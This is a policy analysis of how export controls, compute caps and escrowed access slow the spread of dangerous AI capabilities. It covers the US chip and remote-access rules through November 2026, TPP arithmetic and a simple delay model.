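# Export controls, compute caps and escrowed access: how far they slow the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

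## Three ways to restrict who obtains a capability

Some capabilities of advanced AI models are dangerous if misused. A model that finds software flaws can help intruders as well as defenders, and one that helps biologists could also help someone design a pathogen. Governments and AI developers therefore try to control who obtains such capabilities, or at least how soon, mainly through export controls, compute caps and escrowed access.

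An export control bars a seller from sending a listed item abroad, or to a named buyer, without a government licence. In an early case in the current campaign, the United States began urging the Netherlands in 2018 to stop the Dutch firm ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The Dutch government blocked the sale. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), China would otherwise have had its first such machine in 2019.

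A compute cap limits how much computing power ("compute") an actor may have or use. It can apply to chips held, capacity rented, or the FLOP (single arithmetic operations) used in a training run. A US limit of November 2026 comes close to a cap on rented capacity. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a chip seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company headquartered in China, or in another listed country, access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip score, roughly trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) includes a TechCrunch estimate that the limit equals the output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security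 (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces most US export controls, can still grant the licence, so the limit is a true cap only where the bureau refuses. A compute threshold is weaker still. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but a developer that accepts the duties may train a model of any size.

Under escrowed access, a custodian keeps the capability and lets approved users use it under certain conditions. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, did this with its Mythos model. Harvey (2026) reports in *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* that the company withheld Mythos from ordinary customers because of its cybersecurity capabilities and released it to selected partners.

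### Why compute is the usual point of control

A developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to make an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for restricting compute. Data and algorithms are information. Once somebody publishes a paper or a dataset, others can copy it at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and two people can't use the same computing power at once.

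Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable. Outsiders can detect it, because a large training run takes thousands of chips and a lot of power. (Their example, a cluster of 20,000 H100s, needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling.) Whoever holds the chips can exclude others from using them. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, which they cannot do with talent. Production is also concentrated in very few firms. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties but trained models high only on concentration, since few organisations can build one at the frontier. Trained models are hard to detect and measure.

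These restrictions matter because a model's capability depends partly on compute. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew about 350-million-fold over thirteen years. Developers kept paying for it because larger training runs kept producing better models.

The argument is strongest for the training of large general models and weaker for other cases. Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, so someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) has little need for a giant data centre. Some dangerous models are narrow and take little compute to train. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed limit on chips restricts less each year. A regulator who finds a data centre still does not know what its owner is computing there. Ansari (2026), in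 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also warns that chipmaking may not stay so concentrated for much longer, while the on-chip meters that many proposals assume would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread.

### Where each restriction acts

Chips reach an AI user through a long chain, and the three restrictions act at different places along it.

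The chain begins with chipmaking tools. The most advanced are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. ASML is the only maker, and each machine costs over $100 million. Export control is simplest here because there is one seller, a handful of buyers and a product too large to smuggle in luggage.

Foundries are factories that make chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan's TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. Export rules also restrict whose designs foundries may manufacture, which depends on foundries knowing who their customers are. AI Frontiers reports that a shell company working with Huawei, the Chinese technology firm, illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC before the arrangement ended in 2024.

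Advanced AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory that few firms can make. The controls on chipmaking tools affect memory production too, because China's main memory maker, CXMT, cannot buy EUV machines. In mid-2025, most of the HBM used with Huawei's AI processors still came from abroad, and some of it was smuggled.

By chip controls, most people mean controls on finished chips. Nvidia designs the great majority of data-centre AI chips, and under US rules a chip's performance determines whether it needs a licence. An export control on chips can also include a cap. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, an exporter may ship certain chips to China only while the total stays at or below half of what it has shipped of the same product to US customers. Ansari points out that such controls depend on somebody having other means to check who uses a chip after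 its sale, notice when it moves on through a third country, and stop a barred buyer from renting the same computing power.

Customers rent chips in a data centre through remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using chips in another company's building without receiving any hardware or software. For years BIS advised that selling computing capacity this way was a service outside its rules, because nothing crossed a border. The November 2026 rule reversed that for large amounts of AI compute. Caps fit most naturally at the rental stage, because a data centre can count chips, rented hours and training runs. Sastry and colleagues also discuss building a cap into the hardware by physically limiting chip-to-chip networking, which would prevent anyone from joining too many chips into one training machine.

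After training, the capability is stored in a file of weights, and physical controls no longer apply. If the developer publishes the weights, restrictions at earlier stages cannot undo the release. Licence terms do not help much. For example, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. The United States wrote an export control on the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

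The US government has nevertheless used export law to restrict a finished model. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a related model that the company had released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's foreign employees, and that Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

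Escrowed access, an idea older than its name, applies restrictions at the end of the chain, where people use the model. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, starts from the fact that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can therefore let people use a model without giving them a copy. Laboratories that print DNA to order apply the same principle when they screen each order before filling it. Shevlane's scheme needs one set of controls on who may use the model and for what, and another to stop users from altering the model or rebuilding it without the restrictions. Whoever holds the model can then withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful or shut out a user who abuses it, which is impossible once the user has a copy.

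"Escrowed access" has no settled legal meaning. It overlaps with structured, managed and trusted access, and writers distinguish these terms differently. In ordinary law an escrow agent is a third party, but the custodian of an AI model is usually the company that built it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes making regulators the custodians instead. *Beyond the Binary* uses "verified access" for schemes that let credentialed researchers download a model. Those schemes fall outside the definition used here because the custodian no longer holds the only copy.

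How fast a restriction works also depends on where it acts. Anthropic received its order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day. A ban on chipmaking tools does little at first, since the target still has its old tools and its stock of chips, but it can hold back every later generation of chips that the banned tools would have made.

### Slowing and scrambling

Slowing an actor means delaying when it gains a capability. Scrambling means raising the actor's costs and disrupting its plans, which can hurt it with or without a delay.

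US controls on China seem to have done some of each. AI Frontiers judged in July 2025 that the tool restrictions had significantly slowed Chinese chipmaking. Huawei was on course to make only 200,000 AI chips that year, by the US Commerce Secretary's estimate, while China had legally imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips the year before. The same article found no serious slowing in the progress of Chinese models, at least on standard tests. But the controls still caused Chinese developers plenty of disruption. The founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had named chip bans, not money, as the company's main problem, and DeepSeek had to ration access to its R1 model after release, presumably because it lacked the chips to run it.

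Success therefore has to be measured in more than one way. The most direct measure is compute denied, which is how much more computing power an actor would have had without the control. It is usually given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply that much computing power. Another measure, cost added, covers the higher prices, worse chips and engineering effort involved in getting round the restriction. Sanders, an expert quoted in The Cipher Brief, defends chip controls mainly on this ground, saying they impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese AI even at present levels of smuggling.

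Months of delay is the most important measure for safety and the hardest to estimate, because converting a chip shortage into lost time requires assumptions about algorithms and spending. The value of a month's delay is also disputed. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* says the value of the controls depends on whether transformative AI is two or three years away or more than a decade. A short delay may cover the critical period if transformative AI is near, but a longer timeline gives China time to build its own chip industry, which the controls may have encouraged it to do.

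The last measure is side effects on the controlling country. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) accepts a ban on sales to the Chinese military but argues that shutting US firms out of the whole Chinese market damages the US economy and US security. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes an all-out Chinese effort to end dependence on foreign chips. Controls can also affect bystanders, as they did Fable 5's American customers in June 2026.

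Not every measure of effectiveness suits every restriction. Escrowed access does not deny anyone chips, so the useful measure is how many months pass before an excluded user can get a similar capability elsewhere.

### The comparison nobody can observe

The delay that any of these controls causes is the date when an actor reached a capability minus the date when it would have reached it without the control. Analysts can observe the first date but can only estimate the second, so two careful people can look at the same event and disagree even about whether the control delayed the actor at all.

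The standard case is DeepSeek, which reported in December 2024 that it had trained a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, for $5.6 million. A Brookings commentary took this as a sign that chip controls may be speeding up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to do more with less. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributed the success to holes in the controls: the October 2022 rules let through chips that matched US performance, smugglers brought in others, and slow updates to the rules left time to stockpile. On RAND's reading, DeepSeek had never faced a properly working control, so its success could not show that one fails. Nobody knows how soon the same engineers would have found the same savings with all the chips they wanted, so the matter remains unsettled.

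Analysts usually judge an export control by describing what would have happened without it and defending that description. AI Frontiers argues that if the EUV sale had not been blocked and SMIC had received one machine in 2019, SMIC would probably have bought many more, Beijing would have added public money, and SMIC would likely have passed Samsung and Intel to become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them.

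Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, under two assumptions about China's own chip production. If production grows slowly, the US lead in 2030 is fivefold under a permissive policy and seventeenfold under strict enforcement. If it grows fast, the figures are threefold and fivefold. Strict enforcement therefore more than triples the lead in the first case but adds about two thirds to it in the second. Its effect depends heavily on the growth of Chinese production, which may itself be partly a response to US policy.

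No single source can supply the missing comparison, so the case for or against a restriction has to draw on several kinds of evidence, each with its own limits. Legal texts establish what a seller may not ship and from what date, but not whether sellers obey. Models can be used to estimate the delay caused by denying compute, but any error in their assumptions carries over into the estimate. Policy designs show how a cap could work, but they have not been tested against attempts to evade it. Chip counts can put a range on the compute that reached China, with the smuggled part the least certain. Court cases prove that diversion (the movement of controlled goods to a forbidden buyer or country) took place, though smugglers who get caught may differ from those who don't. Engineering trials show that a tracking device works, but usually against testers rather than a state.

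Trade and company data show prices, lost sales and substitutes, but these also reflect tariffs, subsidies and a worldwide boom in demand. Tests of models measure the capability lag, the time between one group of developers reaching a level of performance and another group reaching it, but do not show what causes it. Access programmes can report whom they admitted but seldom what the people they turned away did next. The outcomes of older controls on nuclear technology, computers, satellites and encryption are known, but these controls are the least similar to controls on AI, since uranium cannot be copied and no earlier controlled good improved as fast as AI has.

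## What the export rules say

Whether a chip sale needs a US licence depends on the chip, the destination country, where the buyer is headquartered and what the buyer plans to do with the chip. A sale that needs a licence may still be approved. BIS reviews some applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it starts from refusal, and others "case by case", which leaves the decision to officials. The bureau has rewritten its list of controlled items several times since 2022, but some of its most important changes have been to how it treats applications.

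The rules can apply to a chip that never enters the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad falls under US export law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS created new rules of this kind in October 2022 for particular companies and activities (K&L Gates, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls on Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). Without them, the controls would not cover most of the chips they target, since Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan.

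### From the first chip limits to the H200

The current controls date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes them as a "calibrated" attempt to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance without unduly interfering in ordinary trade. They therefore covered only the best chips. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at a rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second.

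That score is what the rules now call TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second) × (bit length)

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations it performs a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip reads its memory or exchanges data with other chips.

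The 2022 rule restricted only chips with both a high score and a fast connection, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the connection alone. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. RAND was referring to these chips when it blamed the first rules for letting through hardware that matched US performance.

BIS closed this route in October 2023. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the revision replaced the connection speed test with a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. This makes it harder to split one powerful chip into several small ones that each pass. The revision put chips just under the new limits into a "grey zone", where exporters had to notify BIS before shipping.

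Nvidia redesigned its chip again. The new H20 scored 2,368, less than a sixth of the H100's score, but it had faster memory, which helps when running a finished model. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20. In July it announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August President Trump confirmed a deal under which Nvidia would give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. The published performance limits stayed the same throughout, so the legal texts are a poor guide to what Nvidia could sell in those months.

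The next relaxation, in January 2026, did appear in the written rules. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed that it would refuse licenses to export chips of the H100's class to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved chips below 21,000 TPP to case-by-case review if their memory bandwidth is also below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 2022 limit.

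To get case-by-case review, an exporter must keep its shipments of the product to China and Macau within 50% of its US shipments and certify that the sale won't delay any American order or take foundry capacity from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample before the shipment leaves. The buyer must check its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places.

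Some of these conditions are much easier to verify than others. A laboratory can test whether a chip is an H200, but not who will use it in Shanghai a year later. For that, the rule depends largely on screening by the Chinese buyer. The volume limit scales with American purchases, so if American customers buy twice as many H200s, twice as many may go to China.

Under the January rule, case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia, BIS still applies a presumption of denial. The bureau expected the rule to bring only about 100 more applications a year.

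### Tools, memory and foundries

Limits on chip sales alone would leave China free to make its own chips, so the October 2022 rule also covered chipmaking tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the tool controls a year later. These controls need foreign cooperation because Dutch and Japanese firms make some of the most important machines and could otherwise take the sales that American firms lose. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands had already kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines from China, and that September it began requiring licences for the better models of the previous generation, which use deep-ultraviolet light.

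In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering memory, chipmaking tools, and related software and technology. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says the package contained two new foreign direct product rules and aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its effort to build its own chip industry. The HBM control serves both aims, since AI processors made in China need that memory too.

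A Chinese designer could still send its designs to a foreign foundry. BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring foundries and chip packagers to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the export control, according to an April 2026 notice in the Federal Register. They can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer, an approved packager handles the chip, or the designer meets set criteria to count as "authorised".

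The November 2026 rule narrowed these exemptions. Holland & Knight report that a chip designer headquartered outside Taiwan or two groups of favoured countries can no longer count as authorised. Israeli designers are among those excluded unless BIS has already approved them individually. The change makes it harder for another shell company to do what one linked to Huawei did when it had two million chips made at TSMC, but it also causes some trouble for firms with no connection to China.

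### Chinese companies outside China

A buyer that can open an office in another country can easily avoid a control based on destination. Since 17 November 2023, the rules have therefore required a licence for advanced chips going to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself is located. The rules call the 22 embargoed countries Country Group D:5.

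The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme with country allocations, moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. When the new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters began asking whether the older requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that it had applied all along. The guidance also told genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using chips they already had. In the year between the announcement and the guidance, an exporter could at least have claimed to be unsure whether the requirement applied.

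Neither text settled what happened if a Chinese company rented chips instead of buying them. BIS had touched on rentals in a policy statement published in May 2025 alongside the announcement about the Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS treated supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military-intelligence use or work on weapons of mass destruction. A foreign firm that trained such models could be put on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. A warning sign calls for further inquiry but does not prohibit the sale.

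According to a National Law Review article, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, as companies built data centres there to supply computing power to China. Some of those chips were probably then shipped to China, but as the article points out, a company has little reason to smuggle chips it believes it can rent out legally.

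### The rental rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 15 November and put it into force four days later. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the bureau collects comments.

Under the rule's central provision, chip sellers need a licence if a foreign data centre supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies from the restricted countries. This requirement depends on what the seller knows, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. The limit applies to data centres in every foreign country, including allies, and BIS decides licence applications case by case.

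An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centres". These are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers intermediaries, such as a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

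National Law Review explains that a chip seller must obtain the data centre's own records of its customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer, and be able to produce them for BIS. If the data centre refuses, the seller is treated as knowing about a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt. This is a sensible rule, because sellers could otherwise avoid liability under a knowledge test by not asking. It still depends on the data centre keeping honest records, and a Chinese company renting through a well-disguised front would pass the same checks.

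The duty continues after the sale. An operator that bought its chips for European customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese firm above the limit needs a licence for the change of use. National Law Review adds that sellers must warn buyers of this requirement at the time of sale. An operator also cannot avoid the duty by building the chips into a foreign-made machine. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS has removed the usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

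Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The only exempt work is running "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products, posts or videos for users. A data centre may supply any amount of compute for these systems as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Under the definition WilmerHale quote, the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for such work and may not generate new content. That condition will be hard to check, because a cluster that ranks videos by day can train a language model at night, and the chip seller never sees which software it is running.

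The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. For everyone else, BIS will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its officials cooperate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight count the United Arab Emirates as a sixth destination. An earlier rule had kept an existing licence requirement for chips going there, except for a list of approved entities, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*.

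The exemption for American companies does not cover the rental limit. An American cloud provider can bring chips into its Malaysian data centre without a licence, but it needs one before it rents chips totalling more than 12 million TPP to Chinese firms.

The rule has a larger gap inside the United States. National Law Review observes that it does not cover renting out chips in American data centres, because those chips have never left the country. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor can apparently rent them in Virginia without one under this rule. BIS may have left this gap because American authorities can inspect a data centre in Virginia. The rule also seems to limit how much each data centre or linked group of data centres supplies, not how much a customer rents in total. A Chinese firm could then rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers.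 It would struggle to use them all in one training run without linking the sites, but it could use them for separate experiments or to serve finished models.

BIS used the same document to delete the control on model weights. Under that control, exporting the unpublished weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more would have needed a licence for every destination, with approval likely for close allies and refusal likely elsewhere, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). BIS never enforced the control, so its removal changes little in practice. The government was able to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, when the control was already dormant. Some of the control's purpose survives in the rental limit, which still lets BIS restrict the foreign chips behind the models. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements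 On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence when a customer above the limit uses the chips to train or supply models for companies from the restricted countries.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Dividing 12 million by the H100's score of 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th H100 takes a data centre over the limit. It takes fewer newer chips to exceed it. Nvidia's specification for the B200, from its Blackwell generation, gives about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by 8 gives 36,000 TPP, so the 334th B200 exceeds the limit. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so at most four racks fit under the limit. The counts below follow National Law Review's rough estimates, with the January 2026 line for exports to China added for comparison.

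| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP | Below the 21,000 TPP line for case-by-case review? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | No |

At 40% utilisation, a developer with 758 H100s could do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in 90 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly ten times as much. On 16-bit numbers, the 758 chips have a combined peak speed of about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, but real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40% of the peak, the cluster does 3 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP a second for the roughly 7.8 million seconds in 90 days.

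At the same rate, the cluster would need a little over two years to match GPT-4's training and more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the deleted control on model weights. Training on 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times, because the chips do twice as many operations a second. Even then, a company that stays under the limit at one data centre can't train a frontier model there in a useful time. It can adapt existing models, train small ones or run finished ones. If one copy of a large model needs a few dozen chips, the cluster's 758 H100s could run about twenty copies.

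The limit is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that the Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy without a licence. But officials can license far larger amounts under the January rule. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China itself, about 660 times the number that triggers the rental rule. How much compute Chinese firms can legally obtain depends mostly on how BIS decides such applications, which neither rule determines.

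### Whether BIS may regulate a rental

The legal basis for the November rule is uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate the export, re-export and transfer of "items". A company in Shanghai that rents chips in Johor receives no item, and BIS based its old advice on cloud computing on that reasoning. WilmerHale point out that BIS had also lobbied for a Remote Access Security Act to give it power over such rentals, apparently because it thought it needed the new law. Congress has not passed the bill.

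BIS now calls the rental limit a "logical extension" of its existing controls. It argues that it is regulating the chip, which is certainly an item, and that moving a chip from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as a transfer within the foreign country. This argument is respectable for new shipments, because export law has long set conditions on what a buyer does with a product. It also works reasonably well for an operator that takes on Chinese customers later.

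It works less well for the 90-day deadline. If a data centre imported its chips lawfully in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese customer ever since, the chips have not been transferred and their use has not changed. WilmerHale note that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence would lift here. The rule's threat of "future export restrictions" may reflect this problem, since BIS can deny an operator more chips without proving that it misused the old ones.

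The most contested part is how BIS applies the 2023 requirement to past deployments. The requirement covered chips "for an entity" with headquarters in a restricted country. BIS now says that this phrase "is not, and has never been" limited to the companies that receive the chips. It reads the phrase as also covering a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises anyone who broke the requirement under this reading to report themselves. National Law Review likens the claim to a conjuring trick, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about earlier deployments "contestable".

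This older test and the new limit can give different results. Suppose a small data centre has 500 H100s and rents 300 of them to one Chinese firm. That is under 5 million TPP, well within the new limit, but the firm uses 60% of the centre, so BIS would say that the chips have needed a licence since 2023. A large data centre that rents 5,000 of its 100,000 H100s to the same firm easily passes the older test, because the firm uses only 5% of the centre. But it supplies 79 million TPP and now needs a licence. So even if BIS is right that the older test has applied since 2023, Chinese firms could lawfully rent thousands of chips from large foreign providers until November 2026.

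The wording partly supports BIS, because "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity". But the bureau's conduct counts against it. In May 2025 it described training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of military use, which would be odd if such training were already unlawful without a licence. A year later it told data-centre operators that they could carry on for now. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale take as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

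If BIS is right, some of the computing power that Chinese developers rented between 2023 and 2026 reached them because nobody enforced the rule. If it is wrong, those rentals were lawful, and the progress that Chinese developers made with them is evidence of what happens when a control leaves out rented compute, but much weaker evidence of how well enforcement works.

In accounts published on 1 December, Holland & Knight and Jones Day describe the rule as BIS issued it and mention no amendment. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, a month before the deadline for existing data centres. Morrison Foerster expects the main points of argument to include the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked sites.

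## Models of how a restriction becomes a delay

Export rules are written in terms of numbers of chips and operations per second. To estimate how many months they delay a restricted developer, analysts also need to know how much compute a capability requires and how fast that amount is falling.

### Wider access and better leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two steps between spending and performance. Hardware price-performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how good a model those operations produce. Both keep improving, so the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. Training a model to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

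More actors can therefore afford a given level of performance each year, and every actor gets more performance for the same money. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. Suppose models can plan a serious cyberattack once their performance passes a certain level. The developer with the biggest budget gets there first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the biggest developer is far ahead. A restriction on compute makes an actor reach that level later, but the actor still gets there because the same money keeps buying more performance.

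In the basic version of the model, all developers spend a constant amount, benefit from the same improvements and use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax these assumptions. Leading developers raise their spending faster than others and keep more of their methods secret, which widens their lead. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023. Performance ceilings narrow the lead. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so better efficiency now helps only developers who haven't reached that level. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects a similar narrowing for AI in general, because each extra dollar of training compute buys less improvement, and so "meek" models trained on modest budgets will approach the best ones.

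The access effect is the more worrying of the two for dangerous capabilities, because a model can help someone make a pathogen without being the best in the world. The leader's remaining advantage protects people only if someone uses it to build defences.

### The delay formula

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to train today, and a control leaves an actor with only C/R. The actor's usable compute grows by a factor c each year, and better methods make each FLOP go g times as far. After t years the actor's compute is worth (C/R) × (g × c)^t in today's terms. The actor reaches the capability when this equals C, so (g × c)^t = R, and taking logarithms gives:

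delay = ln R / (ln g + ln c)

R should compare the compute an actor has with the compute it would have had without the control. If a developer would have been short of chips anyway, the control caused only part of its lag.

With R = 10 and no growth in compute (c = 1), the delay is about 2.1 years at g = 3, 1.3 years at g = 6 and 10 months at g = 16. The delay grows with the logarithm of R, so at g = 3, cutting an actor's compute by 90% adds 2.1 years, and cutting the remainder by another 90% adds only 2.1 more. At the same g, if smugglers double the compute of an actor that had a tenth of what it needed, the delay falls from 2.1 years to about 1.5.

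Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) lists three ways chip controls weaken, each changing a different term. Diplomatic splits over who may buy chips could reduce R, China's own chip industry raises c, and better software raises g. The delay is finite whenever g × c exceeds 1. That fits the judgement in Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that hardware controls alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI.

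A ban on chip sales mainly affects R, while a ban on chipmaking tools mainly affects c and causes a delay that grows with time. If an actor's compute would have doubled every year but instead stays flat, then at g = 3 it reaches a capability that needs ten times its present compute about 10 months late, and one that needs a hundred times its present compute about 19 months late. At the other extreme, an actor may stay at a tenth of the frontier's compute while growing as fast as the frontier, where training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year. At g = 6, that actor is only about eight months behind.

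In Rhodium Group's projections for 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly, strict enforcement cuts Chinese compute by a factor of 3.4 compared with a permissive policy, assuming that the American total is the same either way. With c = 1, that cut adds 13 months of delay at g = 3 but only five months at g = 16. If Chinese production grows fast, the factor is about 1.7, which adds under six months at g = 3 and about two months at g = 16. Growth in Chinese compute would shorten all four delays.

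### Where the estimates of g come from

Nobody observes g directly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways of estimating it. Researchers can pick a level of ability and plot the least compute used to reach it each year, or they can fit a statistical model that relates compute, ability and time.

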